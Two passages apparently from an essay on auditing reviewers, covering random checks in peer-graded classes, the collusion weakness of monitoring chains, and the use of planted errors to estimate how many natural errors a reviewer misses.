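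Random checks also seem to work in classrooms. Wright and others used such a system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well. After CrowdGrader, a peer-grading website, began comparing students' marks with the instructor's, the share of students who gave everyone full marks fell to less than half. For very large classes, the same researchers proposed that the instructor check a few students, who would then check others. But *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that such a chain fails completely if monitors have no ethical motives, payments are limited, and each monitor can strike a deal with the next.

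If the employer pays per error, the expert has to read unflagged steps as well as flagged ones, preferably without seeing the reviewer's report. This reveals the natural errors the reviewer missed, except any the expert also misses, but it is slow when errors are rare. If 1% of steps are wrong, the expert must read about 4,000 steps to come across 40 errors, whereas the employer can plant 40 in a single batch. The employer could plant errors routinely and use a smaller number of expert checks to measure how much easier the planted ones are to catch. If a reviewer catches 75% of planted errors but only 20 of the 40 natural errors an expert finds over a year, the employer should use the 50% catch rate to estimate how many natural errors remain.
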